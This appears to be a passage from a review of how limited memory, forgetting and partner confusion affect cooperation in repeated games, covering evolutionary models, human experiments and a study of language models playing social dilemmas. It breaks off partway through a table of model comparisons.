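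Raising the payments didn't improve recall either. People recalled 81.5 percent of the actions with the original payments, which were 5 cents for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. Other participants recalled 80.8 percent when they earned 10 cents for correctly recalling cooperation and 5 for correctly recalling defection, and lost 5 if they took a defector for a cooperator. Winke and Stevens designed this scheme to make forgetting a defector especially costly. But a right answer was worth 10 cents more than a wrong one for either action, so the scheme doubled the stakes without giving people much more reason to concentrate on defectors. A few cents also matters much less to a person than what a hungry bat stands to lose matters to the bat.

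People remembered defections slightly better than cooperation, unlike in the 2011 experiment. They were also better at remembering who hadn't read a newspaper, so this looks like a general tendency to remember negatives rather than a special memory for cheats. The analysis covered 48 people, because a technical fault had made many of the partners' moves less random than intended. In a second experiment, 80 students in Nebraska recalled only 67.1 percent of moves. Those with larger social networks remembered more, perhaps because having many contacts trains memory or because a good memory makes it easier to keep many contacts.

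None of this shows what people do in real relationships. Stevens and colleagues asked only whether people can use TFT with many partners, and suggested that people may rely on general impressions or a partner's reputation instead.

### Falling back on an older memory

The 2011 simulations reversed a player's memory when it failed, which is a reasonable way to represent guessing. Someone who forgets 45 percent of the time and then guesses will be wrong in 22.5 percent of cases, and a wrong memory affects TFT the same way whether it came from a guess or a reversal. A more serious concern is that people may not guess at all, because someone who can't recall what a friend did last week may still remember what the friend did the week before.

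In *Social contact patterns can buffer costs of forgetting*, Stevens, Woike and colleagues (2018) compared the two possibilities. They used the same nine strategies in populations of 90, with ten partners and 100 meetings for each player. A player that forgot a meeting either guessed what had happened or skipped it and used the last meeting with that partner that it could remember. Without forgetting, cooperation reached 98 percent. Averaged over all the conditions they tested, it was 62 percent with skipping and 17 percent with guessing.

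Two TFT players show why the difference is so large:

1. Both cooperate in the first round, so the only thing either can remember is cooperation.
2. If one forgets the last round and falls back on an earlier one, it still remembers cooperation and cooperates again.
3. No defection ever occurs, so there is never a defection to remember. The pair cooperates in every round, however often the players forget.

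A player who guesses will sooner or later defect against a partner who has never defected. Skipping to an older memory also works well against AllD, because AllD's earlier moves were defections too. It misleads a player only when the partner has recently changed its behaviour. In *Supplementary materials*, Stevens, Woike and colleagues found that guessing changed four to five times as many moves as skipping did, compared with the moves of players with perfect memory. Guessing made players defect more, whereas skipping made them cooperate slightly more.

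The error rate in the recall experiment doesn't show whether people who forget a partner's last move use an older memory or guess. The partners moved at random, so either method would have been right half the time, yet the simulations predict very different levels of cooperation for the two. The errors should occur at different times. A person who recalls the move from one meeting earlier is wrong only if the partner has just changed its move, while a person who guesses is equally likely to be wrong either way. The 2011 data are public, so somebody could check this.

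People may also lean towards cooperating when they can't remember what a partner did. In the experiment reported in *A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation*, participants in larger groups cooperated more but were less likely to match a partner's earlier choice. The best of six models included memory that faded with time but no additional goodwill towards larger groups. By its estimate, the memory of a partner's choice was almost gone after about ten trials. A lean towards cooperation would make forgetful people easier to exploit, but their forgetting would be less likely to start a feud between two cooperators.

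### Seeing a few partners often

In the 2011 simulations, players met all their partners equally often. *We'll Meet Again* (Pachur, Schooler and Stevens, 2014) found that people have more contact with some members of their social networks than with others. In the most uneven condition of the 2018 simulations, which followed that study's data closely, a player met its ten partners 33, 23, 15, 10, 7, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1 times.

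Uneven contact helps memory because most meetings are with someone the player has seen recently. The simulations model human memory by setting the chance of remembering a meeting at 0.87(k + 1)^(−0.22), where k is the number of meetings since. When contact is even, a player has about nine other meetings before seeing the same partner again, and remembers the last meeting with that partner 52 percent of the time. A partner who accounts for a third of all meetings returns after about two others, which raises the chance of remembering to 68 percent.

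For a player who guesses, that means 16 percent errors instead of 24. By the table above, 16 percent is still a lot for TFT, so at human rates of forgetting, uneven contact reduced the loss of cooperation by only 7 percentage points when players guessed. When they skipped, it reduced the loss by as much as 53 points in some conditions. Uneven contact also lets cooperators spend more time with one another, because most of their meetings are with a few long-term partners.

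Stevens and colleagues then imitated a network of 150 people by adding 1,400 meetings to each player's 100. With skipping and uneven contact, cooperation stayed high. But the extra meetings were only interruptions, since players kept no partner records for them and earned nothing from them. The simulation therefore tested whether ten relationships can survive frequent interruptions, not whether anyone could reciprocate with 150 people.

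Whether forgetting prevents cooperation therefore depends heavily on an assumption about memory that the recall data don't settle. The 2011 results assume that players guess when they forget and that they divide their time evenly. Changing the assumption about time makes a modest difference on its own, while changing the one about guessing can restore most of the cooperation.

### Mistaking one partner for another

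A player can also remember an act correctly but attribute it to the wrong person. Suppose Bob plays TFT with both Alice and Charlie. Charlie defects, but Bob confuses the two and defects against Alice, who has done nothing wrong. Alice may then pass the defection on to somebody else. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues, 2018) calls this crosstalk. In its model, players keep a separate record for each partner, but with probability γ a player responds to its current partner using its record of the last partner it met.

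If there is any crosstalk, however small γ is, a single AllD player will eventually turn every strict TFT player into a defector, no matter how large the population. Reversed memories do less damage because they sometimes turn a defection into cooperation, so two TFT players still cooperate half the time. Crosstalk only copies existing records from one relationship to another, and TFT never forgives, so cooperative records overwritten because of the defector are never replaced.

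Generous players can limit the damage because they sometimes cooperate after a defection. Suppose there are 16 players, one of them AllD, with b = 3, c = 1 and q = 1/3. If everybody plays with everybody, the generous players earn more than the defector as long as γ is below 0.41. If the players sit in a circle and interact only with their two neighbours, this threshold rises to 0.85, because a player's last partner is often also its current one, and confusing them then does no harm.

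The equations in Reiter and colleagues also allow one to work out who gains from the confusion. When everybody plays with everybody, the long-run payoffs per round are:

| | No crosstalk | γ = 0.41 |
|---|---|---|
| Each generous player earns | 1.84 | 1.73 |
| The defector earns | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| Share of meetings in which the defector receives help | 33% | 58% |

The generous players lose little, because they still cooperate with each other about 95 percent of the time. Most of the change comes from the defector, which benefits when others mistake it for one of their cooperative partners.

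Crosstalk limits how forgiving players can be. Without it, the 16 players could forgive up to about 61 percent of defections before AllD outperformed them. At γ = 0.41, the limit is one third. Within that limit, the level of forgiveness that gives cooperators the largest advantage over a defector rises and then falls as crosstalk increases. A little forgiveness stops defection from spreading when crosstalk is rare, but when crosstalk is common, defection spreads anyway and it becomes more important to avoid rewarding the defector.

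In evolutionary simulations with b = 10, c = 1 and γ = 0.5, cooperative strategies became established on a circle and on a square grid, but not when everyone played with everyone. Having few partners therefore protects against confusion as well as forgetting. However, when Reiter and colleagues made the players along one line of a grid interact ten times as often, defection spread much faster along that line.

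The same mathematics describes people who deliberately pass on the treatment they have received, such as by helping a stranger after being helped. Seeing crosstalk in an experiment would therefore not prove that people had confused their partners. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* notes that most theory and experiments still study each relationship in isolation, which rules out both kinds of crosstalk from the start.

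### Errors in group games

False memories damage cooperation more when several people play a single game. In a public goods game, each member decides whether to contribute to something that benefits the whole group, and can't refuse help to one member without refusing it to all. An error rate that allows a pair to keep cooperating may therefore prevent a group from doing so.

Suppose each player contributes only if it remembers every other player contributing in the previous round, and each memory is wrong 2 percent of the time. Two players must get two memories right in each round after the first, so they get through ten rounds without a mistake about 70 percent of the time. Four players must get twelve right, three each, and they avoid a mistake only 11 percent of the time.

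Cooperation is also much harder to restore in the group. If one member wrongly stops contributing, the other three stop in the next round, and by the round after that nobody contributes. A pair of TFT players can return to cooperation when one of them misremembers a single defection, but a player in the group of four has to misremember three at once to contribute again, and the chance of that is 8 in a million. If players instead contributed whenever at least two of the other three had done so, cooperation would survive a single mistake, but one member could stop contributing permanently and the others would still contribute.

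## Whether selection favours longer memory

The burden of memory matters only relative to its benefit. For TFT, the comparison was with AllC, which remembers nothing. For a player who already remembers the last round, the comparison is between remembering one round and remembering two, and the benefit of the second is harder to find. Some studies compare populations in which everybody remembers more with populations in which everybody remembers less. Others test whether an individual who remembers more does better than neighbours who remember less, which must be true for natural selection to favour a larger memory.

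### What a second round makes possible

Win-stay, lose-shift needs to remember only one round to repair a mistake. But it can't resist invasion by AllD when b is less than 2c, because it cooperates with AllD every other round.

With a longer memory, a player can punish for longer and still forgive. The all-or-nothing rule cooperates only if the two players made the same move as each other in each of the last k rounds. With k = 1 this is win-stay, lose-shift. With k = 2, a mistake leads to two rounds of mutual defection, and AllD gets b only every third round. A player who defects once against the rule saves c and then goes through k rounds of mutual defection, losing b − c in each. In a very long game, defecting is therefore unprofitable if

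k ≥ c/(b − c).

One round of memory is enough if b is at least 2c, two rounds if b is at least 1.5c, and three rounds if b is at least 4c/3. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2023) also gives 4c/3 for three rounds.

Suppose b = 1.8, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, so that mutual cooperators each earn an expected 8 points per relationship. AllD earns an expected 9.5 points against win-stay, lose-shift, but 6.6 against the two-round rule. The second round of memory therefore keeps defectors out, and it could lower a player's payoff by up to 1.4 points per relationship before AllD did better. Generous TFT can also resist AllD at this benefit with only one round of memory. However, AllC can drift into a population of generous players, whereas all-or-nothing players exploit AllC after the first mistake.

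Remembering a second round also allows a strategy to be what Murase and Baek call a friendly rival. A rival never lets the other player earn more than it does; TFT and AllD are examples. A friendly rival also cooperates fully with copies of itself, even when players make mistakes. No memory-1 strategy does both, but roughly eight of the 65,536 deterministic memory-2 strategies do (about 0.012 percent).

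Taking turns is a less clear case. In a snowdrift game, each player does best by doing the opposite of its partner. For example, if two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, each would dig alone if the other refused. Suppose a player gets 1 for mutual cooperation, 2 for defecting against a cooperator, 1.5 for cooperating with a defector, and 0 for mutual defection. Two players who take turns defecting while the other cooperates average 1.75 each, compared with 1 if both always cooperate.

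Players need only one remembered round to do this. If I defected last time while you cooperated, I cooperate now and you defect. Nowak calls this SWAP. In the alternative, HOLD, both players keep their roles until a mistake changes them, and over a very long game this also averages 1.75. Evolving memory-1 populations usually go wrong as follows:

1. HOLD earns slightly more than SWAP against random memory-1 strategies, so a population that starts at random moves towards HOLD.
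2. In this example the defector's role pays better. A greedy variant of HOLD defects after any round in which both players made the same move, so it gets that role more often and replaces ordinary HOLD.
3. Two greedy players both hold out for the better role and spend about half the game in mutual defection. SWAP would earn them more but can't invade.

Nowak calls this the Hold-trap. In populations of 1,000 with frequent mutation, it kept memory-1 strategies from reaching the maximum payoff in most snowdrift games. Memory-2 strategies reached the maximum in all 289 games he tested, which also included prisoner's dilemmas and two easier kinds of game. When he started the memory-1 populations with SWAP players, they too reached the maximum in every game. Players can therefore take turns without remembering a second round. Remembering it helps here because it offers many more stable ways to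 share the gains, and populations evolve to use one of them.

### Populations in which everyone remembers more

The clearest gains come from remembering one round, including the player's own move. Baek and colleagues compared sets of strategies in populations of 100. When players remembered nothing, defection always prevailed. With deterministic reactive strategies, the population spent 61.9 percent of its time at AllD in their main example. With deterministic memory-1 strategies, and when cooperating reduced a player's payoff only slightly, win-stay, lose-shift was the most common strategy, at 26.0 percent, and AllD fell to 10.9 percent. When the reduction was too large for win-stay, lose-shift to resist AllD, win-stay, lose-shift had a share of 7.8 percent and AllD had 26.6 percent.

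*Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* puts the same comparison into a formula. It gives the benefit-to-cost ratio at which players cooperate half the time, when selection is weak and the game is endless and free of mistakes. For deterministic strategies the ratios are

(5τ + 1)/(τ + 5) for reactive strategies, and

(529τ + 239)/(239τ + 529) for memory-1 strategies,

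where τ depends on who interacts with whom. In a population of N players who all meet equally often, τ is −(N − 1). With 100 players, b must therefore exceed about 5.3c if strategies are reactive, but only about 2.3c if players also remember their own last move. At b = 3 and c = 1, that difference decides whether cooperation is the more common move.

Longer memories lower the ratio further when relationships last. When relationships are likely to end soon, populations of players with short memories do better because there is little history to use. Frequent mistakes also favour strategies that ignore the player's own moves.

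This pattern might suggest that a longer memory makes cooperation stable where it was unstable before, but Glynatsi and colleagues show that this isn't so for strategies that respond only to the other player's moves. They looked for strategies that never defect first and against which nobody can gain by defecting. With one round of memory, the limit on forgiveness is the 1 − c/b already given for generous TFT in long games. With two rounds, such a strategy must meet two conditions:

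- After two defections, it cooperates with a probability of at most 1 − c/b.
- After one defection and one cooperation, it cooperates with a probability of at most 1 − c/(2b), averaged over the two possible orders.

The second condition comes from a partner who alternates between cooperating and defecting. Over two rounds this partner loses c once, and in each round it receives b with probability p or p′, depending on the order of its last two moves. It earns (p + p′)b − c on average, which must not exceed the 2(b − c) it would get by cooperating both times. With b = 3 and c = 1, the player can forgive up to five times in six after a single defection, and up to two times in three after two.

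If a strategy only counts defections over n rounds, the limit falls by c/(nb) with each defection. Suitable strategies therefore exist for every memory length, even a single round, as long as b is greater than c.

If cooperation requires a small enough sacrifice, longer memory raises the ratio of possible strategies that sustain cooperation to those that sustain defection, so a random mutation is more likely to produce a cooperative one. In simulations where players remembered one, two or three rounds, cooperation increased with memory length, but much less when players could only count defections. The strategies that evolved with two rounds of memory were more likely to punish a defection in the most recent round than one in the round before, which players who only count defections can't do. Counting doesn't save memory in this model, because the player has to know when each defection happened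 to drop the oldest from the count.

Murase and Baek found almost no benefit from longer memory in populations where everyone meets everyone. They compared deterministic memory-1 strategies with a larger set that also included memory-2 and memory-3 strategies. With eight players, b = 6 and c = 1, players cooperated nearly all the time when limited to memory-1 strategies and about 80 percent of the time with the larger set. Only the larger set contained mutants that could displace win-stay, lose-shift. A larger set of strategies thus includes more that undermine cooperation as well as more that sustain it.

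Dividing the population into 1,000 pairs changed the result greatly. Players interacted only within their pair and usually imitated each other, but occasionally copied someone from another pair. AllD beats win-stay, lose-shift within a pair because it earns more than its partner, but cooperators earn more when pairs are compared, so players in other pairs copy them. Win-stay, lose-shift therefore kept spreading to new pairs and then losing to AllD there. Friendly rivals succeed both within and between pairs. When strategies could use up to three rounds of memory, cooperation came close to 100 percent even when b was low, compared with an intermediate level for memory-1.

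Memory length itself evolved in these simulations. Without selection, players would have remembered an average of 1.5 rounds. In pairs with frequent mutation, they remembered close to the maximum of three rounds of their partner's moves, and fewer rounds of their own. In small mixed populations, or when b was low, memories became shorter than 1.5 rounds because AllD and other simple strategies did well under those conditions.

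Nowak's results suggest another reason why the models give different results. In large populations with frequent mutation, memory-1 strategies that could randomise reached the maximum payoff in every prisoner's dilemma, so remembering a second round could not improve on it. When he allowed only near-deterministic responses, memory-1 strategies did poorly in most games, but memory-2 strategies still reached the maximum in all of them. To some extent, randomising can therefore substitute for longer memory. Glynatsi and colleagues also allowed randomising and still found a benefit from longer memory, but their populations were smaller and mutations were rare.

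### The memory dilemma

An individual may gain nothing from a longer memory even if everyone would be better off with one. Against a known partner, a player needs no more memory than the partner has. *Small games and long memories promote cooperation* (2014) reports that, similarly, in evolving populations a strategy that resists every invader with the same memory length also resists those with longer memories. Longer memory still spread when each game had few players, because the population kept drifting between cooperation and defection, and strategies with longer memories were better at taking over during these turnovers. If remembering more lowered a player's payoff, longer memory would be less likely to spread.

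In *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* (2022), Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues let players with different memories learn against each other. Each player was limited to one type of strategy (unconditional, reactive or memory-1). Players occasionally tried a random new strategy of their own type, and were more likely to keep it if it earned more against their current partner. Schmid and colleagues used the average payoffs over the whole learning process to work out which type would spread in a large population.

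When cooperation had a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.6, and payoffs had a moderate influence on learning, memory-1 players averaged 0.154 per round with each other. A reactive player among them averaged 0.184. The reactive type therefore took over, and the average fell to 0.140. Schmid and colleagues use the term "memory dilemma" for cases like this, where the type that would earn the most if everyone belonged to it can't resist invasion by another type, usually one that remembers less. They found a qualitatively similar result for memory-2 players against memory-1 players.

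The simpler players won because they were quicker to learn to defect. A memory-1 player picks four probabilities at random, and most combinations lead to a middling rate of cooperation. A reactive player picks two and an unconditional player one, so they are more likely to land on nearly full defection, which is advantageous when cooperation is hard to sustain. To test this explanation, Schmid and colleagues drew four random numbers for every type of player and averaged them to get the simpler strategies. The simpler players then behaved in extreme ways less often, and the dilemma disappeared. The dilemma returned when the simpler players used the most extreme of the four numbers instead of the average.

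The dilemma therefore comes from searching for a strategy, not from storing a record of a partner. An animal that inherits a good rule would avoid it, as would a person who learned one from somebody else. The dilemma also weakened when learners responded very strongly to payoffs. Memory-1 players could then persist if the cost of cooperation was low, though at some intermediate costs the outcome depended on which type was common at the start.

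Longer memory can also reduce cooperation when players use it to judge many acquaintances. In *Limited memory can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation* (2012), Horváth, Kovářík and Mengel placed players on a network, where they learned about others from a fixed number of recent interactions, both their own and their neighbours'. Cooperation failed to develop when this number was very small, became widespread at around five to ten, and declined again with longer memories, even though the model put no penalty on remembering more. These players combined their information into expectations about others, so the best length isn't comparable with the two or three rounds in the other models. Experiments such as *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* vary the number of rounds that players can remember.

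### What price longer memory could bear

Most of these models include no cost for memory. Baek, Glynatsi, Nowak, Schmid and their colleagues subtract nothing from a player's payoff for remembering more, and Murase and Baek note that their model has no complexity cost. Their results therefore show, at most, the benefit of longer memory before its costs are subtracted.

The payoffs that Schmid and colleagues report make it possible to work out a break-even price for remembering one's own last move as well as the partner's. If only reactive and memory-1 players are present and payoffs strongly influence learning, the highest prices memory-1 can bear, as a percentage of b − c per round, are:

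| Cost of cooperating, c/b | To invade reactive players | To keep reactive players out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 10.9% |
| 0.2 | Cannot invade | 9.5% |
| 0.3 | Cannot invade | 4.9% |
| 0.4 | Cannot invade | 0.8% |
| 0.5 or more | Cannot invade | Cannot keep them out |

At c/b = 0.2, a population of memory-1 players gets an average payoff about 25 percent higher than a population of reactive players. Yet a rare memory-1 player does slightly worse than the reactive players around it, even when nothing is deducted from its payoff for the extra memory. Once memory-1 is common, it can persist even when the deduction is quite large.

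A second full round shows the same pattern in the report's usual example, with b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.9 and 1 percent of moves going wrong. Suppose some players use win-stay, lose-shift and others use the two-round all-or-nothing rule, and all of them start by cooperating. Their expected payoffs per relationship, before any price, are:

| Common strategy | Its users earn | A rare player of the other strategy earns |
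|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 19.5 | 19.0 |
| Two-round rule | 19.1 | 16.4 |

After a mistake, the two strategies try to resume cooperation at different times. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates after one round of mutual defection, while its partner waits for two. The partner therefore defects while win-stay, lose-shift cooperates, then both defect again, and the cycle repeats until another mistake happens to end it.

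If memory carries no penalty, the two-round rule does better than win-stay, lose-shift only once it makes up about 15 percent of the population. When nearly everyone uses it, the penalty for remembering the second round could reach 2.8 points per relationship before win-stay, lose-shift did better. But a population of two-round players earns less than a population of win-stay, lose-shift players, because each mistake interrupts cooperation for longer. So selection could maintain a longer memory that leaves everyone slightly worse off. Remembering a second round would raise the population's payoff only where b is too low for win-stay, lose-shift to keep AllD from invading.

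In *Cooperation and the Evolution of Intelligence* (2012), McNally, Brown and Jackson simulated players whose moves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma or snowdrift game were chosen by small artificial neural networks. Mutations could add or remove neurons, and each neuron reduced a player's fitness. Larger networks evolved despite this penalty. Selection for them was strongest while cooperation was becoming established, when a player gained most by telling cooperators from exploiters. Larger networks in some players also favoured larger networks in others.

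This result is a counterexample to the idea that any penalty on cognition must favour the simplest strategy. Partners in these populations varied, so a flexible response was often useful, whereas tit-for-tat's punishment state goes unused once everyone cooperates. The result is weaker evidence about memory in particular, because a bigger network can also process the same information in more complex ways. The penalty per neuron is also an assumption of the model, and nobody knows how it compares with the one real animals face.

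### Replacing the history with a running count

Zhang and colleagues call their running tally coordinated reciprocity. It works as follows:

1. The tally starts at zero and can rise to a fixed threshold.
2. It goes up by one after each round in which both players make the same move, unless it is already at the threshold.
3. If the players make different moves, it goes down by one, or stays at zero if it is there already. If it was at the threshold, it drops all the way to zero.
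4. The player cooperates when the tally is at the threshold and defects otherwise.

With a threshold of 1, this strategy is the Showoff automaton. With a threshold of 2, it is the two-round all-or-nothing rule with a different opening. With a threshold of 5, it needs only six possible values, which fit in three bits, while a full record of both players' moves over five rounds takes ten bits. The all-or-nothing rule can also be written as a count, so much of the reduction in memory comes from storing a summary rather than from this particular strategy.

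Zhang and colleagues proved that nobody can gain by deviating from coordinated reciprocity in an endless game if the threshold is at least c/(b − c), the same condition as for the all-or-nothing rule. In their calculations, two players with the same threshold recovered from mistakes better than two all-or-nothing players whose memory length equalled that threshold. Players with different thresholds often cooperated well, whereas all-or-nothing players with different memory lengths did not. Thresholds of 1 and 2 must be an exception, because at those values the two kinds of rule respond identically after the opening.

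In a large population with two strategies, coordinated reciprocity took over from a wider range of starting mixtures than TFT or win-stay, lose-shift did, although against AllD this required a threshold above 3. A rival strategy that compares the two players' total defections did slightly better against coordinated reciprocity. However, AllC could drift into a population of that rival, and coordinated reciprocity then exploited AllC and took over.

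The tally takes little memory to store, but it takes several rounds to fill. Two players with a threshold of 5 defect for five rounds before they first cooperate, which doesn't reduce their average payoff in an endless game but reduces it considerably in a short one. With b = 1.2 and c = 1, a threshold of 5 is enough to keep AllD from doing better if the game never ends. At δ = 0.9, the threshold has to be at least 8, and two players who use a threshold of 8 earn only 43 percent of what they would have earned by cooperating from the start.

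## How people and language models cooperate with restricted memory

In most models of longer memory, players store past rounds correctly and use every round they can store. Real players may ignore what they remember or follow a habit when they are unsure, so we can't predict how people will play just from how often they forget a partner's move.

Experiments on this question restrict memory in different ways. The number of past rounds a player can use with each partner is easily confused with the number of partners the player must track. Remembering four rounds with one partner takes as much storage as remembering one round with each of four partners. But only a player with several partners has to match records to individuals, and a longer record retains an old defection for more rounds.

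### A memory task between rounds

In *Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Milinski and Wedekind (1998) had students play the repeated prisoner's dilemma either continuously or with an interruption after every round to play the card game Memory. Players of Memory turn over cards to find matching pairs and must remember where they saw each one. Remembering the cards therefore left students less working memory, the small store people use to hold information they need right away, for their partner's moves.

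Without interruptions, most students used win-stay, lose-shift strategies, which Milinski and Wedekind call "Pavlovian," and the rest used generous TFT. When the card game interfered, more students used generous TFT. Milinski and Wedekind had predicted this shift because generous TFT requires less memory.

Some of the students' apparent generosity could have come from tit-for-tat players who forgot their partner's last move and cooperated to be safe, rather than from a deliberate choice of a simpler rule.

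Students who kept using Pavlovian strategies despite the interruptions did better in the prisoner's dilemma and worse at Memory. This suggests that a more complex strategy has a cost for people, because remembering more about the partner leaves them less able to remember other things. But this cost was measured in missed pairs of cards, which can't be compared directly with b and c. The students also chose how to divide their attention, so the trade-off may partly reflect which game each student cared about more.

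Later experiments suggest that having to keep replacing the contents of working memory interferes with people's strategies. Holding extra items in mind did not have this effect. A tit-for-tat player has to replace its record of the partner's last move after every round.

### Longer records for people

The experiment in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* controlled exactly how much history players could use by showing it on a screen, whereas a card game takes up an unknown amount of memory. The participants were 368 students at Beijing Normal University, who played in groups of eight and got a new random partner from their group in each round. The screen showed what the two players had done in their last L meetings with each other, where L was 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 depending on the group. Partners stayed anonymous, so students couldn't add anything from their own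 memory.

Each student had seven possible partners, whatever the value of L, and met each of them about 21 times over 150 rounds. The payoffs were those of a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, plus one point for each player in every round.

At the start, students in all conditions cooperated about half the time. Without a record, cooperation fell to about 10 percent. With a record of any length, it dipped at first and then rose above 50 percent. Over the last 70 rounds, it was highest when students saw two past meetings, at about 60 percent. The researchers report that this was significantly higher than with no record or four meetings, but don't report the same for one or three. This is strong evidence that a short record sustains cooperation much better than none, but only weak evidence that two meetings is the best length.

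Between 70 and 80 percent of the students were conditional cooperators, who generally cooperated if the partner had done so in at least half of the meetings on the screen. The researchers describe such a student's chance of cooperating with another conditional cooperator as

(n/L)^(αL) × (1 − σ^L),

where n is the number of those meetings in which the partner cooperated, α is about 0.097 and σ is about 0.30. The second factor represents the temptation to defect against a partner with a perfect record, which weakens as the record gets longer. If the partner has always cooperated, the formula gives a 70 percent chance of cooperation after one meeting, 91 percent after two and 99 percent after four.

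The first factor represents the effect of past defections, which grows with the length of the record. If the partner defected in half of the meetings, the chance of cooperation is 80 percent with two meetings on the screen and 76 percent with four. After a record of only defections, students were also less likely to return to cooperation if the record covered more than one meeting. A longer record therefore makes good relationships more stable and bad ones harder to repair. The researchers chose α and σ to fit the same cooperation rates they wanted to explain, so the close fit is not independent evidence for the formula.

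### Longer records for language models

Experiments with language models can test much longer records. A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so earlier rounds can affect its choices only if the experimenter includes them in the prompt. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of past rounds in the prompt from 0 to 80. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds, with a 99 percent chance of continuing after each round. Opponents never changed, so the conditions differed only in the length of the record.

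Liu and colleagues tested seven models in four games. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, these were a public goods game with three players, a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the return, and the traveler's dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. Cooperation fell as the record grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and generally stayed high in the other ten. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves in five of the combinations:

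| Model and game | 0 visible rounds | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47 | 99 | 92 | 36 | 17 | 21 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prisoner's dilemma | 36 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0 | 100 | 51 | 47 | 46 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods game | 0 | 73 | 75 | 50 | 13 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trust game | 5 | 100 | 98 | 92 | 99 | 98 |

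In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation declined in only two of the seven models as they saw more past rounds. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1 percent of its moves with two visible rounds and 20.6 percent with 80, and most of the drop occurred by five rounds. Mistral-7B fell from 96.9 to 85.3 percent. Some of the 18 declines were small, such as Mistral-7B's from 37.8 to 34.8 percent in the trust game. All seven were small or older open models, so their cooperation rates are a poor guide to how current models behave.

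Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to old defections that remain in the prompt. A defection stays in the prompt for two rounds when the model sees two rounds of history and for 80 when it sees 80, together with any retaliation that followed. To test whether prompt length itself caused the decline, they kept the record at 80 rounds in the trust game but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, but it recovered less when they left in more real rounds.

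The content of the record therefore matters much more than its length. But the invented rounds also gave the models a good reason to trust their partners, which any reciprocator should respond to. These models had a perfect record of past rounds and responded to it, so they had trouble forgiving rather than remembering.

In a small experiment in *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues had language models play 20 rounds against a program that always defected. Deleting defections from the record of play did not restore cooperation. Cooperation was about 5 percentage points lower after the deletion, but it fell just as much in matches with an intact record. The models had nothing to gain by cooperating, because the program would defect regardless.

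In Liu and colleagues' experiment, cooperation often declined more when models wrote out their reasoning before moving. When Llama-3.3-70B could see 80 past rounds of the trust game, it cooperated every time if it gave only its move, but 6.9 percent of the time if it reasoned first. Its reasoning often listed past defections, which may have made retaliation easier to justify.

Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on written reasoning from the public goods game that considered the long-term benefits of cooperation. With 80 visible rounds, the training raised cooperation from 50 to almost 100 percent in that game. It also raised cooperation from 85 to 100 percent in the prisoner's dilemma, although none of the reasoning came from that game. However, 98 percent of the selected reasoning ended in a decision to cooperate, so the training may simply have taught the model to cooperate. Matches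 between copies of the trained model don't test whether it would still retaliate against a defector.

### Whether a longer record helps the player who has it

The paper on the Beijing experiment suggests that its results could help explain why human working memory is so limited. It proposes that people with a larger working memory would find it harder to establish cooperation and would therefore have lower fitness. They would also need a bigger brain, which uses more energy.

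The experiment does not test this explanation. Natural selection depends on how a person with a longer record does among people with shorter ones, but everyone in a group saw the same number of past meetings. A person who remembers four meetings can also choose to ignore two of them. And people use working memory for much more than cooperation, so even a real disadvantage in this game might have little effect on how working memory evolved.

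In one version of the public goods game, Liu and colleagues had a copy of GPT-OSS-20B with a two-round record play with two copies that had 80-round records. The copy with the short record contributed 33 percentage points more often than the others. A player who contributes gives up 1 point, and each of the three players receives half a point, so in any round a player who doesn't contribute earns 1 point more than one who does. The copies with long records therefore each earned about a third of a point more per round than the copy with the short record.

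Replacing players who had short records with players who had long ones also reduced the group's total earnings. If people behaved the same way, a person with a longer memory would do better than others in the group but make the group as a whole worse off. The Beijing researchers' explanation works only if the person with the longer memory does worse. But an advantage within one group doesn't determine which memory length would spread, because that also depends on how much players with long memories earn from each other. It is also doubtful that language models can show how human memory evolved.

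### More partners to remember

None of the experiments above required people to remember what several different partners had done. *A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation* reports an experiment in which participants had up to five partners at a time, each shown as a face, and saw no record of earlier rounds. In each of 180 rounds, the participant played with one partner, usually chosen at random. A new partner joined in about 10 percent of the rounds, and in about 20 percent either player could end the relationship. The partners were computer programs, but participants thought they were playing with other people in the room.

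The researchers analyzed data from 83 people after excluding four who had defected almost every time. A player who cooperated gave up 30 points, and the partner gained 60. Participants cooperated in 57 percent of rounds and copied their partner's previous move in 70 percent.

To explain why participants in larger groups cooperated more but copied less, the researchers use a model in which people rely on their usual tendency when they are unsure what a partner did:

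1. Confidence in a memory fades. If a participant last met a partner d rounds ago, the model sets the participant's confidence in the correct memory of that partner's move at (1 + 0.638^d)/2. This is 82 percent after one round, 55 percent after five and 51 percent after ten, where 50 percent would be a pure guess.
2. A less certain memory has less influence on the decision. When participants are sure of what happened, a partner's defection counts about three and a half times as much against cooperating as a partner's cooperation counts in favour of it.
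3. A participant's general tendency to cooperate or defect does not fade, so it matters more as the memory becomes less certain.

Participants in larger groups waited longer to meet the same partner again, so they relied more on their general tendency, which for most was to cooperate. The model also includes a running impression of how cooperative each partner is, and this impression does not fade with time.

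The researchers compared six models with different assumptions about how well people remember a partner's last move and whether a larger group directly makes them more cooperative. The scores below measure how well each model predicts choices that weren't used to fit it, and lower scores are better.

| Memory of the partner's last move | No direct effect of group size | Direct effect of group size |
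|---|---|---|
| None | 16,499 | 16,481 |
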